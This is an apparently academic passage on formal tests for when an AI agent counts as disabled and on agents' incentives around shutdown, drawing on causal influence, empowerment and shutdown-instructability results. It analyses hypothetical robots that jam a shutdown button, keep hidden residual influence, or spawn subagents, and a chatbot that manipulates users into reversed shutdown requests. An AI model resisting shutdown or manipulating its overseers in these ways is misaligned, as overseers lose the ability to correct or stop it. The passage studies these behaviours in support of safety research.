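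### An arrow can be idle

A diagram of the robot's whole working life needs an arrow from its commands to the crates, because the commands move the crates in some states. The arrow stays in the diagram after somebody cuts the power to the motors, so the path test would classify an UNPLUGGED robot as active. Everitt and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of causal diagrams, which cannot easily express causal relationships that change over time.

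The remedy is to judge influence separately in each state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) did this for robots that learn to handle objects, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a robotic arm can move an object on a table only when the object is within reach. They draw the diagram for a single step, fix the present state s, and delete every arrow that carries no dependence in that state. The agent is "in control" of a variable if the arrow from its action to the variable's next value remains, which happens exactly when at least two actions give that next value different probabilities.

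They measure the strength of the dependence by conditional mutual information:

C(s) = I(S′; A | S=s) = average over actions a of D( P(S′ | s, a) ‖ P(S′ | s) )

Here S′ is the variable's next value, and P(S′ | s) gives its probabilities when the action is random. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The result measures, in bits, how much information the action gives about the next value. It is zero exactly when the choice of action does not affect that value.

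For a WORKING robot that picks one of its eight commands at random, five commands leave the crates in their present arrangement: the four that do nothing, and the one that calls for the arrangement they are already in. The present arrangement therefore has probability 5/8 and each of the others has probability 1/8. Since the command fully determines the result,

C = 5/8 × log₂(8/5) + 3 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 1.55 bits

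| Condition | Influence on the next crate arrangement | Influence on the robot's next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| WORKING | 1.55 bits | 0 |
| FROZEN | 0 | 0 |
| UNPLUGGED | 0 | 0 |
| SEALED | 0 | 3 bits |
| SUCCEEDED | 0 | 0 |

UNPLUGGED scores zero although its crates move at every step, because the present arrangement already determines the next one.

Seitzer and colleagues assume that the state includes everything relevant. This assumption matters in the lamp example, where the robot's influence on the lamp is 1 bit if the state includes N and 0 if it doesn't. A modeller who wants to find an agent's incentives should condition on what the agent can observe or remember, since it can't use anything else.

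Seitzer and colleagues prove that experimenting with a single policy is enough to detect control if the policy gives every action a positive probability. If two actions lead to different outcome probabilities, such a policy will sometimes choose each of them. A policy that leaves actions out can hide the agent's influence. For example, a WORKING robot that starts in arrangement 1 and always issues command 5 never moves a crate, so its record looks just like that of a FROZEN robot. An operator has to impose other commands to tell them apart.

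Under this measure, an arm that moves away from an object within its reach still counts as influencing the object's position, because another action would have touched it. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as potentially counterintuitive, but it is the right result for a test of disablement, since an agent that could act but holds back is still active.

A score of zero covers only the next step, so the measure would miss the leaky robot's delayed effect on the storeroom's temperature. A SEALED robot might also have one memory setting that prompts a maintenance system to restore its motors. So the modeller still has to check every reachable state and every variable that could pass an effect along.

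An agent can also have an effect through another agent, for example if a robot without motors still has a loudspeaker. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same kind of measure for how much one agent's action influences another agent's next state. The measure conditions on the acting agent's state, so if that state leaves out the other agent's situation, it can miss influence as it did with the lamp.

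When the probabilities are unknown, researchers have to estimate them. Seitzer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an object's next position, and compared its predictions for 64 randomly chosen actions. They tested how well this method separated states where the agent had influence from states where it didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a simulated task with a robotic arm, the method scored 0.97, compared with 0.79 for a detector that relied on physical contact and 0.46 for one that used the attention weights of a Transformer, a type of neural network. These are good results for guiding a robot's learning, which was their purpose. They are weaker as evidence that an agent is disabled, because a single missed route of influence could matter, and Seitzer and colleagues report that their networks sometimes missed the link between actions and objects.

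They also tried using the measure as a reward. With no other reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. An agent with this reward gets no reward once it can no longer influence the object, whatever then happens to the object, so it has a reason to avoid becoming disabled.

### Paths through the shutdown button

Causal diagrams can also help to show whether an active agent has a reason to interfere with its own shutdown. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive for this purpose. Let D be the agent's decision, X some variable such as a button press, and U the agent's utility. Suppose the agent makes its best decision, but X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this substitution changes its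 expected utility:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where both expectations take account of what the agent has observed.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to U. If no path leads from D to X, then X is the same under every decision. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but may have no way to bring this about. If no path leads from X to U, then changing X does not change utility. In either case, the substitution has no effect.

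The proof of the other direction uses an example that can be built for any diagram with the path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X takes the value it would have had under decision 0, utility falls to 0.

In the storeroom, the robot decides whether to jam the shutdown button. Jamming affects whether the operator can press it, the press affects whether the robot stays on, and staying on affects the reward. This path makes an incentive to control the press possible, but doesn't establish that the robot has one. As given earlier, staying on is worth 16, the operator presses an unjammed button with probability ½, and jamming reduces the reward by 1.

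| Value of being disabled | Best choice | Expected value | Expected value if only the press is as it would be under the other choice | Incentive to control the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jam | 15 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | Jam | 15 | 8 | Yes |
| 15 | Leave alone | 15.5 | 16 | Yes |
| 16 | Leave alone | 16 | 16 | No |
| 20 | Leave alone | 18 | 16 | Yes |

In the first row, for example, the robot jams the button, which subtracts 1 from its reward. If the press then happened as though the robot had not jammed the button, the robot would get ½ × 16 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 7. The last row requires a bonus for being off, on top of the rewards from the crates.

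All five rows have the same diagram. When being disabled is worth 0 or 2, the robot gains by preventing the press, and when it is worth 20, the robot gains from the press. At 16 the robot has no incentive either way. At 15 it has a slight incentive to prevent the press, but not enough to make jamming worthwhile. A path to the button therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but its size and sign depend on the value of being disabled. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results cannot be used to compare the strengths of incentives.

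The absence of a path is more informative, because it rules out the incentive for any choice of numbers. But the agent may still affect the button as a side effect. Suppose the robot's reward doesn't depend on the button, and the quickest route to arrangement 4 pushes a crate against it. The robot has no instrumental control incentive on the button, but it blocks the button whenever it follows its best policy. Carey calls this an impact incentive, and proves that a diagram allows one whenever the decision can affect both the variable and the agent's utility, even if the variable has no effect on utility.

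The result also depends on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey's example is a program that uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, it may have an incentive to control the future state of the world. If the modeller treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, so a diagram with no path to the shutdown button is reassuring only if there is an independent reason to draw the agent that way.

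When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock with the code 9, 9. An agent that has entered 9 as its first digit has a reason to control the second, but one that entered 8 does not, because the lock will stay shut. Similarly, the robot might have to open a panel before it can jam a button. Carey treats the other decisions as chance events and applies the same path criterion to rule out an incentive at one decision whatever the agent does at the others.

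### When a human can ask for shutdown

Carey and Everitt use these tools to work out when a shutdown request protects the person who makes it. Their shutdown problem is any causal model with one agent, two decisions and a path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

in which each arrow may stand for a longer chain. D₁ is what the agent does before the request, H is the human's request, with H=0 meaning "shut down", and D₂ is the agent's response. S records whether the system has shut down, with S=0 meaning that it has, and U is now the human's utility instead of the agent's. Keeping D₂ apart from S allows for an agent that decides to comply but cannot, because it has already created subagents that won't stop. It also allows for a human who pulls the plug whatever the agent decides.

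They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If someone sets the request to "shut down", the system shuts down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour ensures that the human always requests shutdown when, given what the human knows, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping.
- Caution: E[U under do(S=0)] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does not leave the human below a neutral level of utility, which the model sets at 0.

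The intervention in the first condition matters because a weaker version of obedience covers only requests that actually occur, so an agent could satisfy it by making sure nobody ever asked. Caution closes a different loophole, in which the agent makes itself so indispensable that turning it off would do the human too much harm.

Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions together guarantee the human an expected utility of at least 0. Suppose the operator of the storeroom robot sees either a clear aisle or a person in it, each with probability ½, and the human utilities are as follows:

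| What the operator sees | Robot continues | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 10 | 1 |
| Person in the aisle | −20 | −1 |

The robot meets the caution condition, because always shutting down gives ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. A vigilant operator requests shutdown when a person is in the aisle, and an obedient robot stops. The expected utility is then ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5.

The general proof divides the situations in the same way. Where continuing is worse than stopping, vigilance ensures a request and obedience ensures a shutdown, so the human gets exactly what do(S=0) would have given. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Averaging over all situations gives

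E[U] ≥ E[U under do(S=0)] ≥ 0

where the second inequality is the caution condition.

In the example, the expected utility falls to −5 if the operator never asks the robot to stop or the robot never obeys. Without caution, even a timely request may not be enough. If the robot's earlier actions had made stopping with a person in the aisle worth −19 instead of −1, the operator would still ask and the robot would still obey, but the expected utility would be ½ × 10 + ½ × (−19) = −4.5.

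Carey and Everitt's own example is a chatbot that may manipulate its user, and it has the same structure as the lamp. The user wants the conversation to continue (L=1) or to end (L=0) with equal probability. If M=1 when the chatbot manipulates the user and 0 otherwise, the request is

H = M xor L

Manipulation reverses every request, but users still ask for shutdown half the time, so counting requests would not detect the manipulation. The user gets a utility of 1 from a conversation they want, −1 from one they don't, and 0 from a shutdown. Their expected utility is therefore ½ if the chatbot obeys without manipulating them, and −½ if it manipulates them and then obeys.

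A third chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The two reversals cancel, so it also gives ½, but it is disobedient. It does well only if it has guessed correctly what the user wants. If the user came to care only about having requests followed, this chatbot would give −1, worse than shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it does at least as well as shutting down under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

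The conditions are difficult to meet in practice because vigilance has to hold with probability 1, and both vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a goal subject to all three conditions, but they note that a designer who already had the human's utility function could just build an agent to maximise it.

### What counts as S=0

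Obedience, vigilance and caution all refer to S, but Carey and Everitt give no test for when the system and its subagents have shut down. Every theorem about the three conditions therefore depends on how the modeller interprets S.

S=0 could mean that the robot's own process has halted, or that the robot and anything it started have no further influence on the crates. Suppose the robot's controller keeps running in SEALED but stops in FROZEN, UNPLUGGED and SUCCEEDED. In those three cases, its eight commands are only settings that somebody could impose from outside.

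| Condition | Process halted? | No further influence on the crates? |
|---|---|---|
| WORKING | No | No |
| FROZEN | Yes | Yes |
| UNPLUGGED | Yes | Yes |
| SEALED | No | Yes |
| SUCCEEDED | Yes | No |

The readings differ on SEALED and SUCCEEDED, in opposite directions. If S=0 means a halted process, a robot that responds to every request by entering SEALED is disobedient, even though it can no longer touch a crate, while one that enters SUCCEEDED is obedient, even though its program still holds the crates in place.

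SUCCEEDED shows how the theorem can remain true and lose most of its practical value. Suppose people get a utility of 1 while the crates are in arrangement 4, and would get 5 if the robot and its program both let go of them. If S=0 means that the robot's process has halted, the robot meets all three conditions:

- It is obedient, because it halts whenever anyone asks.
- The human counts as vigilant without asking, because continuing and halting both give 1.
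- It is cautious, because 1 is above 0.

The theorem's guarantee of a utility of at least 0 holds, but pressing the button changes nothing that the human cares about. If S=0 means no further influence, continuing gives a utility of 1 and shutdown gives 5. A vigilant human must then ask for shutdown, and an obedient robot must also stop its program, so the human gets 5. The modeller could fix the first reading by counting the program as one of the robot's processes, but would then need a rule for which processes belong to the robot.

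The influence reading also makes Caution ambiguous, because Caution uses the intervention do(S=0), which could produce either FROZEN, where the crates stay still, or UNPLUGGED, where other workers move them. People may value these outcomes differently, so the expected utility under do(S=0) is undefined until the modeller specifies which one the intervention produces. The modeller must also specify how the agent stops, since an abrupt halt and an orderly handover can both end its influence but do very different amounts of harm.

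The influence reading is closer to what Carey and Everitt want from shutdown, but it makes S much harder to observe. An operator can check whether a process is running now, whereas "no further influence" is a claim about everything the agent could do later. The modeller still has to choose a causal test. Suppose the robot responds to a shutdown request by giving up everything except its switch for the lamp, while the worker's switch stays in a position the robot does not know. If the test compares only fixed commands, the lamp is on half the time whichever command the robot gives, so S is set to 0. But the robot can still look at the lamp, flip its switch if necessary, and keep the lamp on for as long as it likes.

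## Measure how much influence is left and set a threshold

The tests so far give only a yes or no answer, but a machine that has stopped working usually keeps a little influence. A modeller therefore has to measure that influence and set a threshold below which the machine counts as disabled. The usual measure is empowerment, the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into a chosen later variable.

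### Empowerment as channel capacity

A channel is a table of probabilities with one row for each action. The row for action a gives the probability of every value of the later variable Y under do(A=a). Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define the measure with three quantities from information theory:

- The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before anyone observes it. Four equally likely crate arrangements have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them.
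- The mutual information I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A) is the average amount of that uncertainty that disappears when somebody learns the action.
- The channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce.

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to Y:

empowerment = maximum over p(a) of I(A; Y)

where p(a) is the probability of choosing action a.

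As calculated earlier, when a WORKING robot picks among all eight commands at random, its command carries 1.55 bits of information about the next crate arrangement. The robot can raise this to 2 bits by using only commands 1 to 4, with probability ¼ each. The arrangement then has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the command removes all of it. Two bits is the maximum because there are only four arrangements.

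When each action has one certain result, empowerment is always the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can choose between. The five conditions are of this kind:

| Condition | Empowerment over the crates | Empowerment over the robot's memory |
|---|---|---|
| WORKING | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 0 |
| FROZEN | 0 | 0 |
| UNPLUGGED | 0 | 0 |
| SEALED | 0 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |
| SUCCEEDED | 0 | 0 |

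Salge and colleagues write that "vanishing empowerment is equivalent to the agent's death". By that standard, a SEALED robot is dead if empowerment is measured only over the crates, but more alive than a WORKING one if the robot's memory is included. Empowerment, in bits, measures how many results the agent can tell apart and choose between, without giving extra weight to results that matter.

Capacity describes what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the mutual information under the agent's actual policy, which it calls effective empowerment. The paper examines how an AI assistant trained to help one person affects a bystander. In simulated grid worlds, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the set-up. This measure suits that question,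 but it would classify a working robot that always issues command 4 as disabled, because its commands never vary.

### Which variable, how far ahead, and with what feedback

Empowerment originally measured the effect of an agent's actions on its own sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) calls this observation empowerment and distinguishes it from state empowerment, which uses the environment's actual state. If somebody covers a WORKING robot's camera, its observation empowerment over the crates falls to 0 while its state empowerment stays at 2 bits. The robot can still drop a crate on someone, so an operator should measure state empowerment.

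*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that state empowerment exceeds observation empowerment by at most the greatest uncertainty about the state that can remain after the observation. If the camera shows only whether the crates are in arrangement 4, observation empowerment is 1 bit. A reading can leave three arrangements possible, so the limit on the difference is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, while the actual difference is 1 bit.

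The result also depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps between the first action and the measurement. The SEALED robot with leaky insulation has no influence on the storeroom's temperature after one step and some influence after two. In an example from *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026), an agent moves left or right around a ring, and in one version the effect of a move depends on a clock with two alternating phases. Over one step, the median empowerment is 1.05 bits with or without the clock. Over two steps, it is 1.12 bits without the clock and 1.66 bits with it, because the clock makes the order of the moves matter.

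Tsiokos counts only the sequences of actions that an agent's initial budget can cover. Under this rule, a working robot with a flat battery has zero empowerment, even if a solar panel is about to recharge it. An operator who relied on the rule could therefore declare the robot disabled shortly before it starts moving again. Tsiokos acknowledges that the rule can overestimate or underestimate empowerment when budgets refill.

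Feedback matters too. The original definition is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, and it looks only at the final observation. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, describe a closed-loop version by the researcher Philippe Capdepuy, in which the agent can react to what it sees. It replaces mutual information with directed information:

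I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = I(A₁; O₁) + I(A₁, A₂; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ | O₁, …, Oₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. For the lamp whose hidden second switch doesn't move, the open-loop empowerment over the lamp's final state is 0 bits. With directed information over two steps, the first term is 0 because the hidden switch makes the lamp's first state independent of the first command. The second term can be 1 bit because the first state and the two commands together determine the second state.

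Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but a test of disablement has to handle exceptions such as the lamp. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig use a closed-loop version that covers the whole course of events. They note that it is never smaller than the open-loop version or the version for the final state, so if it is zero, the other two are also zero.

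The agent's initial knowledge has a similar effect, as with the robot that could see the worker's switch. Salge and colleagues report that an agent that cannot tell which state the world is in has at most the average empowerment of one that can, and that partly informed agents fall in between.

Abel and colleagues extend directed information to any two periods. An operator could use their version to measure how much the commands issued after a shutdown at step 10 can affect observations between steps 20 and 30. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) compares this definition with the two older ones, and the comparison shows that "zero empowerment" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the variable, the horizon and the feedback.

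### Checking a calculation on systems with no control

Tsiokos checks the calculation on two systems in which the right answer is zero. The first keeps changing but allows only one action, so its channel has a single row and a capacity of 0 bits at every horizon.

In the second system, an outside schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. The rows of the channel are then identical, so the capacity is again 0. But a modeller who mistakes the schedule for the agent's action will calculate 1 bit of empowerment instead of 0.

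An operator could make the same mistake with the UNPLUGGED robot. Suppose the operator repeatedly sends commands 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and the workers happen to move the crates in the same rhythm. Every record then pairs a command with the arrangement of the same number, and treating the records as a channel gives an estimate of 2 bits. If the operator sends the commands in random order instead, the pairing disappears and the estimate falls towards zero. This is why Salge and colleagues insist on ruling out any common cause of the action and the outcome, such as time in this example.

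### Exact zero is rare

Continuous quantities such as temperature need a model of noise. Suppose that Y is the agent's input multiplied by a gain, plus random noise that follows a bell curve. If the average square of the input cannot exceed a limit P, usually called the power, the capacity is

C = ½ log₂(1 + gain² × P / noise variance)

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix version of this formula, in which one matrix selects the quantities to measure.

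The leaky SEALED robot fits the one-dimensional formula. One extra unit of processor power raises the storeroom's temperature by 0.1 after two steps, so the gain is 0.1. We set P to 1.

| Storeroom | Noise variance | Gain² × P / noise variance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty, with people coming and going | 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 bits |
| Still, with a precise thermometer | 0.0001 | 100 | 3.3 bits |

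The robot and the leak are the same in both rows. In the still room, the faint warmth of a sealed processor carries more information than a working robot does by moving crates. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, the robot would count as disabled in the draughty room and active in the still one.

The capacity also grows without limit as the noise shrinks. *C-STEP* (2026) derives the capacity of an agent whose actions have deterministic results, after adding a little noise to those results. The capacity equals the largest entropy the agent can give its results, minus a term that depends only on the noise. Each halving of the noise's standard deviation adds one bit. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend that anyone reporting empowerment also state the resolution or noise model and the horizon.

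Some formulas for controllers omit the noise term. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares courses of action using ½ ln |Σ|, where Σ describes the spread of final states, noise included. The missing term is the same for every course of action, so leaving it out doesn't change which one scores highest. But an agent without influence no longer scores zero. With a noise variance of 0.0001, it would score about −6.6 bits, so a modeller has to restore the missing term before using the result as a test of disablement.

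Influence can also fade without any natural cut-off. Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the lever does nothing and the light goes on or off at random. In each later room, the lever works a little more often, and in the last it always works. Empowerment rises smoothly from zero along the row, so the threshold between "disabled" and "active" has to be chosen on other grounds. If the threshold is meant to predict what the agent will do, the agent's own goal is the natural basis for choosing it.

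### When every choice is worth the same

By the value-based definition, an agent is disabled if all its available actions have equal expected value for its goal, both now and in every situation it could reach later. An equivalent condition is that its best and worst policies have the same value:

spread = highest expected value of any policy − lowest expected value of any policy = 0

A WORKING robot gets 16 by always holding arrangement 4 and 2 by always holding arrangement 1, so its spread is 14. In the other four conditions, the robot's commands cannot change the crates, so the spread is 0.

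The spread compares an agent's choices within one condition, whereas the shutdown-avoidance incentive compares two conditions. The second term in that comparison, the expected value if the agent is disabled, is a single number only when the spread is zero. Otherwise, the supposedly disabled agent still has choices that matter, so the expected value depends on those choices and can vary by as much as the spread.

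An agent can have a lot of influence even when none of its actions helps with its goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls works. With the first set, the person can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each of three steps, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but none of the switches helps with any of the goals. With the second set, the person can reach every goal, but their empowerment is only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first set.

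The value-based definition ignores such influence, which makes it suitable for predicting incentives but not for judging safety. If all four crate arrangements earned the same reward, a WORKING robot would count as disabled even though it had full use of its motors. It would have no reason to prefer one arrangement over another, but it could still block a fire exit by accident.

An operator may not know the agent's goal either. In that case, the safe course is to require that all the agent's policies have equal value under every possible goal that depends on the outcome. This is the same as requiring zero influence, because if two policies gave some event different probabilities, a goal that scored 1 for that event and 0 otherwise would value them differently.

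Csaky's *Prediction and Empowerment* uses a similar comparison with a threshold. One of its algorithms treats a controllable variable as relevant only if different interventions on it change the expected future reward, or what the agent can learn about its task, by more than a set amount. Applied to disablement, the reward part of this rule would classify an agent as disabled when the spread in its expected future reward is below the threshold.

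A threshold on the spread is easy to interpret because it is in units of reward. If an agent's remaining choices have a spread of at most 0.5, keeping those choices is worth at most 0.5 to the agent, so it would not give up 1 unit of reward to protect them.

### A small influence can be worth a lot

The total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. Let P and Q be the distributions of outcomes under two actions, and let the agent's utility u lie between m and M. Then

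E_P[u] − E_Q[u] = sum over outcomes y of (P(y) − Q(y)) × (u(y) − m)

Subtracting m changes nothing, because the differences P(y) − Q(y) add up to zero. The outcomes that are less likely under P contribute zero or less, so leaving them out cannot lower the sum. For the others, u(y) − m is at most M − m, and their differences add up to the total variation distance. Therefore

difference in expected value ≤ (M − m) × total variation distance

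*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this bound to study how much worse off an AI adviser can leave the person it advises. The bound is exact for a goal that assigns the value M to every outcome more likely under P and m to the rest.

A small residual influence can still create a large incentive if the range of utilities is wide. Suppose that one of the SEALED robot's memory settings has a 0.1% chance of prompting a maintenance system to restore its motors, and the other settings have none. The distance is then 0.001. If utilities lie between 2 and 16, the setting can raise expected utility by at most 0.014. If they span a range of one million, it can raise expected utility by 1,000, and an agent that could secure this setting before shutdown would give up nearly that much to do so.

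Measuring such influence in bits makes it look even smaller than it is. In the draughty storeroom, the leak carries only 0.007 bits. Running the processor one unit above normal gives the room a 54% chance of being warmer than normal two steps later, compared with 46% for one unit below. If a warm room were worth one million under some goal, choosing the higher setting over the lower would add about 80,000 in expected value.

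The reason is that, for small influences, capacity can shrink with the square of the distance. Two commands that give an event probabilities of 0.4995 and 0.5005 are 0.001 apart but carry less than a millionth of a bit. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality gives a guarantee for any capacity of C bits:

total variation distance ≤ √(1.39 × C)

For 0.007 bits, this guarantees only that the distance is at most about 0.1.

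Small effects can also accumulate. Oberman considers two processes whose probabilities for the next action and state differ by at most κ at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the values of the processes differ by at most κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.001, this bound is 0.004 when γ = ½, but 10 when γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100. An agent with a high discount factor may therefore have a strong reason to use an influence that an agent with a low one would ignore.

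A modeller can use the first bound to set a threshold. If utilities range over one million, the total variation distance must stay below 0.000001 to keep the difference in value below 1. Testing cannot establish this in practice, because detecting such a small shift in the probability of an event with even odds would take trillions of trials. Limiting the range of the agent's utility is more promising, since it makes the same residual influence worth less to the agent. If the range is unknown or unlimited, no nonzero threshold on influence alone can guarantee a small incentive.

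### Verdicts on the five conditions

The table applies the tests to the storeroom robot. It omits the rank test because that test needs continuous quantities, and it omits dead-ends because they depend on the task and its deadline.

| The robot is disabled if… | WORKING | FROZEN | UNPLUGGED | SEALED | SUCCEEDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole state, including memory, never changes again | Active | Disabled | Active | Active | Disabled |
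| only one arrangement is reachable, counting all times together | Active | Disabled | Active | Disabled | Disabled |
| only one arrangement is reachable at each step | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| a diagram of its whole life has no path from commands to crates | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| no path remains after removing arrows that are idle in this condition | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
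| the crates have the same probabilities under every policy | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| no other command would have changed the crates in the case at hand | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| its empowerment over the crates is zero | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| its empowerment over the crates and its memory is zero | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Active | Disabled |
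| every policy has the same expected value | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| it cannot bring about its own destruction | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled |
| its process has halted | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Active | Disabled |
| neither it nor anything it started influences the crates | Active | Disabled | Disabled | Disabled | Active |

Six of the rows agree because nothing in the storeroom happens by chance and every arrangement has a different reward. In other settings, these tests can give different results.

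The implications below assume that all the tests cover the crates at every later step, that policies can respond to anything the agent observes, and that the agent's utility depends only on the crates. Under these assumptions, closed-loop empowerment is zero exactly when the probabilities of what happens to the crates are the same under every policy. This is because empowerment is the capacity of a channel in which each row gives those probabilities for one policy, and the capacity is zero exactly when all the rows are identical.

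| If this is true… | …so is this | Counterexample to the converse |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state never changes again | Only one arrangement is reachable, counting all times together | SEALED, where the memory still changes |
| Only one arrangement is reachable, counting all times together | Only one arrangement is reachable at each step | UNPLUGGED, where the workers move the crates through a fixed cycle |
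| Only one arrangement is reachable at each step | The probabilities are the same under every policy | An unplugged robot among workers who arrange the crates at random |
| No path leads from commands to crates | The probabilities are the same under every policy | A command that pushes a crate and starts a conveyor that brings it back |
| No policy would change the outcome in any possible case | The probabilities are the same under every policy | The lamp whose hidden switch changes at random at every step |
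| Empowerment over crates and memory is zero | Empowerment over the crates is zero | SEALED, with 3 bits over its memory |
| Closed-loop empowerment is zero | Open-loop empowerment is zero | The lamp whose hidden switch stays put |
| The probabilities are the same under every policy | Every policy has the same expected value | A WORKING robot that earns the same reward for all four arrangements |

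Halting the process is different from removing the robot's influence on the crates. As SEALED showed, a running robot may have no such influence. And if a robot's controller has crashed but its motors still have power, a command from outside would move the crates.

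## Decide what being disabled is worth to the agent

Two modellers can agree that a robot's actions have stopped mattering and still disagree about whether it has a reason to avoid being disabled. Suppose staying active is worth −7. If one modeller values being disabled at 0, because rewards have stopped, the robot gains 7 by being shut down. If the other values it at −10, because a penalty continues at every step, the robot loses 3. Cohen and colleagues could prove their theorem about incapacitated agents without choosing a value for being disabled, but the incentive to avoid shutdown can't be calculated without one.

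Martin and colleagues used two formal definitions of an agent's death to work out where such numbers come from. Their agents take turns with the environment, choosing an action and then receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

### Death as missing probability

The probabilities of all possible next percepts normally add up to 1, but in a semimeasure they may add up to less. Suppose the only possible percepts are "aisle clear" and "aisle blocked", and a semimeasure gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that no percept arrives. Their agent is a rule that maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so without a new percept it can't act again and the interaction ends.

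According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the number a semimeasure gives to a finite sequence of any length is the probability that the full sequence begins that way. If "clear, clear" has probability 0.5 and its possible one-step continuations add up to 0.45, the missing 0.05 is the probability that the sequence stops right after "clear, clear". The missing probability can differ from one history to the next, so a semimeasure can represent any pattern of risk, such as a 1% chance of death at the first step and 50% at the tenth.

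The idealised agent AIXI treats each environment it considers as a program. Some programs stop producing output, and because of the halting problem, no algorithm can sort these from the rest. AIXI therefore predicts with semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

### Death as a state

Their second definition resembles FROZEN. An agent is in a death-state if the environment will return one fixed percept at every later step, whatever the agent does. Only the reward in that percept, not the observation, affects the agent's choices, because the reward determines what dying is worth.

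The two definitions are equivalent when the death reward is 0. To prove this, Martin and colleagues take an environment with missing probability and build a second one that assigns the missing probability to a new death-percept, which repeats forever once it appears. All other percepts keep their old probabilities. Every policy then has the same value in both environments, because the death-percept adds only zeros to the sum of discounted rewards.

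The result holds for every policy, so it doesn't require AIXI or perfect optimisation, and the agent needs no representation of death. But it depends on the death-state's reward being zero. If the reward were 0.2 per step and the discount factor 0.9, the death-state would be worth 2, while the end of all percepts would still be worth 0.

### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.9. Staying active is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, and the end of percepts is worth 0, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes staying active worth −0.7 / (1 − 0.9) = −7, but the end is still worth 0, so the agent now has a reason to seek it.

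If death is an explicit state, its reward can fall along with the others, from 0 to −1. That state is then worth −1 / (1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent still prefers to stay active.

| Model of being off | Rewards | Value of staying active | Value of being off | Incentive to avoid shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts end | Original | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Percepts end | Lower by 1 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Death-state | Original | 3 | 0 | 3 |
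| Death-state | Lower by 1 | −7 | −10 | 3 |

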